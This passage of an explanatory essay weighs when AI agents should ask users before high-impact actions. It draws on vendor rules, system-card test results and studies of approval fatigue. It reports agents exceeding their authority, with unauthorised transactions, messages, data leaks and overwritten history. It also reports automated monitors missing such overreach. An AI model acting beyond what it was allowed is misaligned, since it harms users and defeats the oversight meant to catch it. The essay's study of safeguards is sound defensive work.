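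OpenAI also requires the user to take over for the last step of a password change and to get past a browser's security warning. In the refund example, the employee explicitly asked for both the refund and the email, but under OpenAI's rules the agent would still have to confirm each at the time, though it could combine the two questions. Claude in Chrome would probably have to leave step 9 to the employee, because its ban covers financial transactions as well as purchases.

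Google also has a separate safety system that can block an action or mark it as needing confirmation. It covers payments, messages and changes to data, including deletion, among other categories. Developers can switch off some of these categories, and they have to write the code that asks the user for confirmation. Google's sample code prints an explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would automatically approve every action that needed confirmation.

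Claude in Chrome has three modes. In manual mode, the user approves each action or, in the older side panel, a plan for the whole task. In automatic mode, an automated check reviews each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes refers the decision to the user. The third mode skips approvals. Automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in an October update that automatic mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

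### Do agents recognise a high-impact step?

An agent can follow these rules only if it can tell which clicks they apply to. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls it "irreversibility blindness" when an agent treats "Confirm Delete" just like "Next". The paper proposes the concept but does not measure how common the problem is.

Some designs set rules for when an agent must ask first. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and a separate language model judges whether each button click does. *VeriOS* (2025) describes an agent that classifies the whole screen instead. If the screen looks untrustworthy, the agent must ask a question before it acts.

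Before releasing Operator, an early browser agent, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks that resembled expected use. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

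OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before actions like these. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. It may have assumed that people catch nearly every error once the agent asks, since the two figures are so close.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer tests in simulated workplace applications. OpenAI made them deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and items that look alike, as orders 1034 and 1043 do. The table shows how often two models caused unintended outcomes, with and without written rules about when to ask.

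| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, with rules | GPT-6 Astra, no rules | GPT-6 Astra, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

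The rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. This suggests that Sol could usually recognise a payment but often didn't stop for one unless told to. Without the rules, GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol, and the rules helped it less. The results don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click could have got an excellent score.

Permission also has to match the current task. OpenAI tested Dots, its always-on agents, on chains of related tasks where the limits of their authority kept changing. Moderate breaches, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

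Anthropic found a similar weakness in the automated check for Claude Code. It collected 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

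The wrong refund is this kind of error. Any competent agent can tell that "Submit refund" sends money, and the employee did authorise a refund, but a different one. Claude Code's check would have particular trouble catching this because, as Anthropic described it, the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. A click at a given point on the screen looks the same to it whichever order is open. A check for GUI agents has to read the page, which also exposes it to any misleading text there.

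### Do people read the requests?

The largest study of approval habits suggests that most people don't reject dangerous commands when a coding agent asks for approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 13.6% of them rejected the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

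People also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A needless question at step 3 therefore costs more than 50 cents, because it makes the person less likely to catch the error at step 9.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers may have taken less care than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. A shop employee who knows which customer complained might do much better. But a refund page for order 1034 looks ordinary, unlike the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

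Smaller studies support this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents how they handled permission requests. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

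With the testers' 13.6% catch rate, a question before the $80 refund would be worth only 22 cents, less than it costs. The table shows the smallest refund worth asking about, with the error rate still at 2% and the cost of a question at 50 cents.

| Chance that the person catches the error | Ask about refunds above |
|---|---|
| 90% | $28 |
| 13.6% (average tester) | $184 |
| 5% (after 50 or more requests) | $500 |

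So under this rule, an agent should ask inattentive people less often, but it would be better to ask them questions they will read. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may contain more to object to, but people evidently do object when a request gives them a real decision to make. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

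For the refund, a useful request would show the order number, customer and amount next to the employee's original instruction. These details have to come from the page. If the agent misclicks and opens order 1034, its own record will still list order 1043 as open. A request based on that record would read "Refund order 1043?", and the employee would reasonably approve it. A screenshot of the review page would show her that the open order is 1034.

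### The case against frequent requests

Frequent approval requests can cancel the benefit of using an agent. If the employee could issue the refund and write the email herself in two minutes, and each approval takes her ten seconds, an agent that asks for twelve approvals saves her no time. Futurism argued when Operator launched that needing confirmation for important steps undercuts an agent's promise to act on the user's behalf. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google's price advantage depends partly on how often confirmations interrupt the work.

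An agent can spend more time waiting for approvals than a person spends giving them. If it works overnight and asks its first question at midnight, it may do nothing more until nine the next morning. It could put the question aside, prepare other refunds, and present them all in one list, but a list of 100 refunds encourages the reviewer to skim.

Too many approval requests can also make people less safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turned off its limits entirely. Others approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote standing permissions so broad that almost any program could run.

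An alternative to asking a person to approve every risky action is to have a second model review them. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the agent's restricted workspace and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial examples in which agents overstepped their instructions.

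Anthropic reports that its automatic mode also does better in real use. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

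The objection is convincing against asking at every step, and it gets stronger as agents improve. If the refund agent opened the wrong order only once in 1,000 tasks, asking an attentive employee would be worth the cost only for refunds above about $556. A single question before a large payment takes ten seconds and leaves the other eleven steps to the agent, so the objection to it is much weaker.
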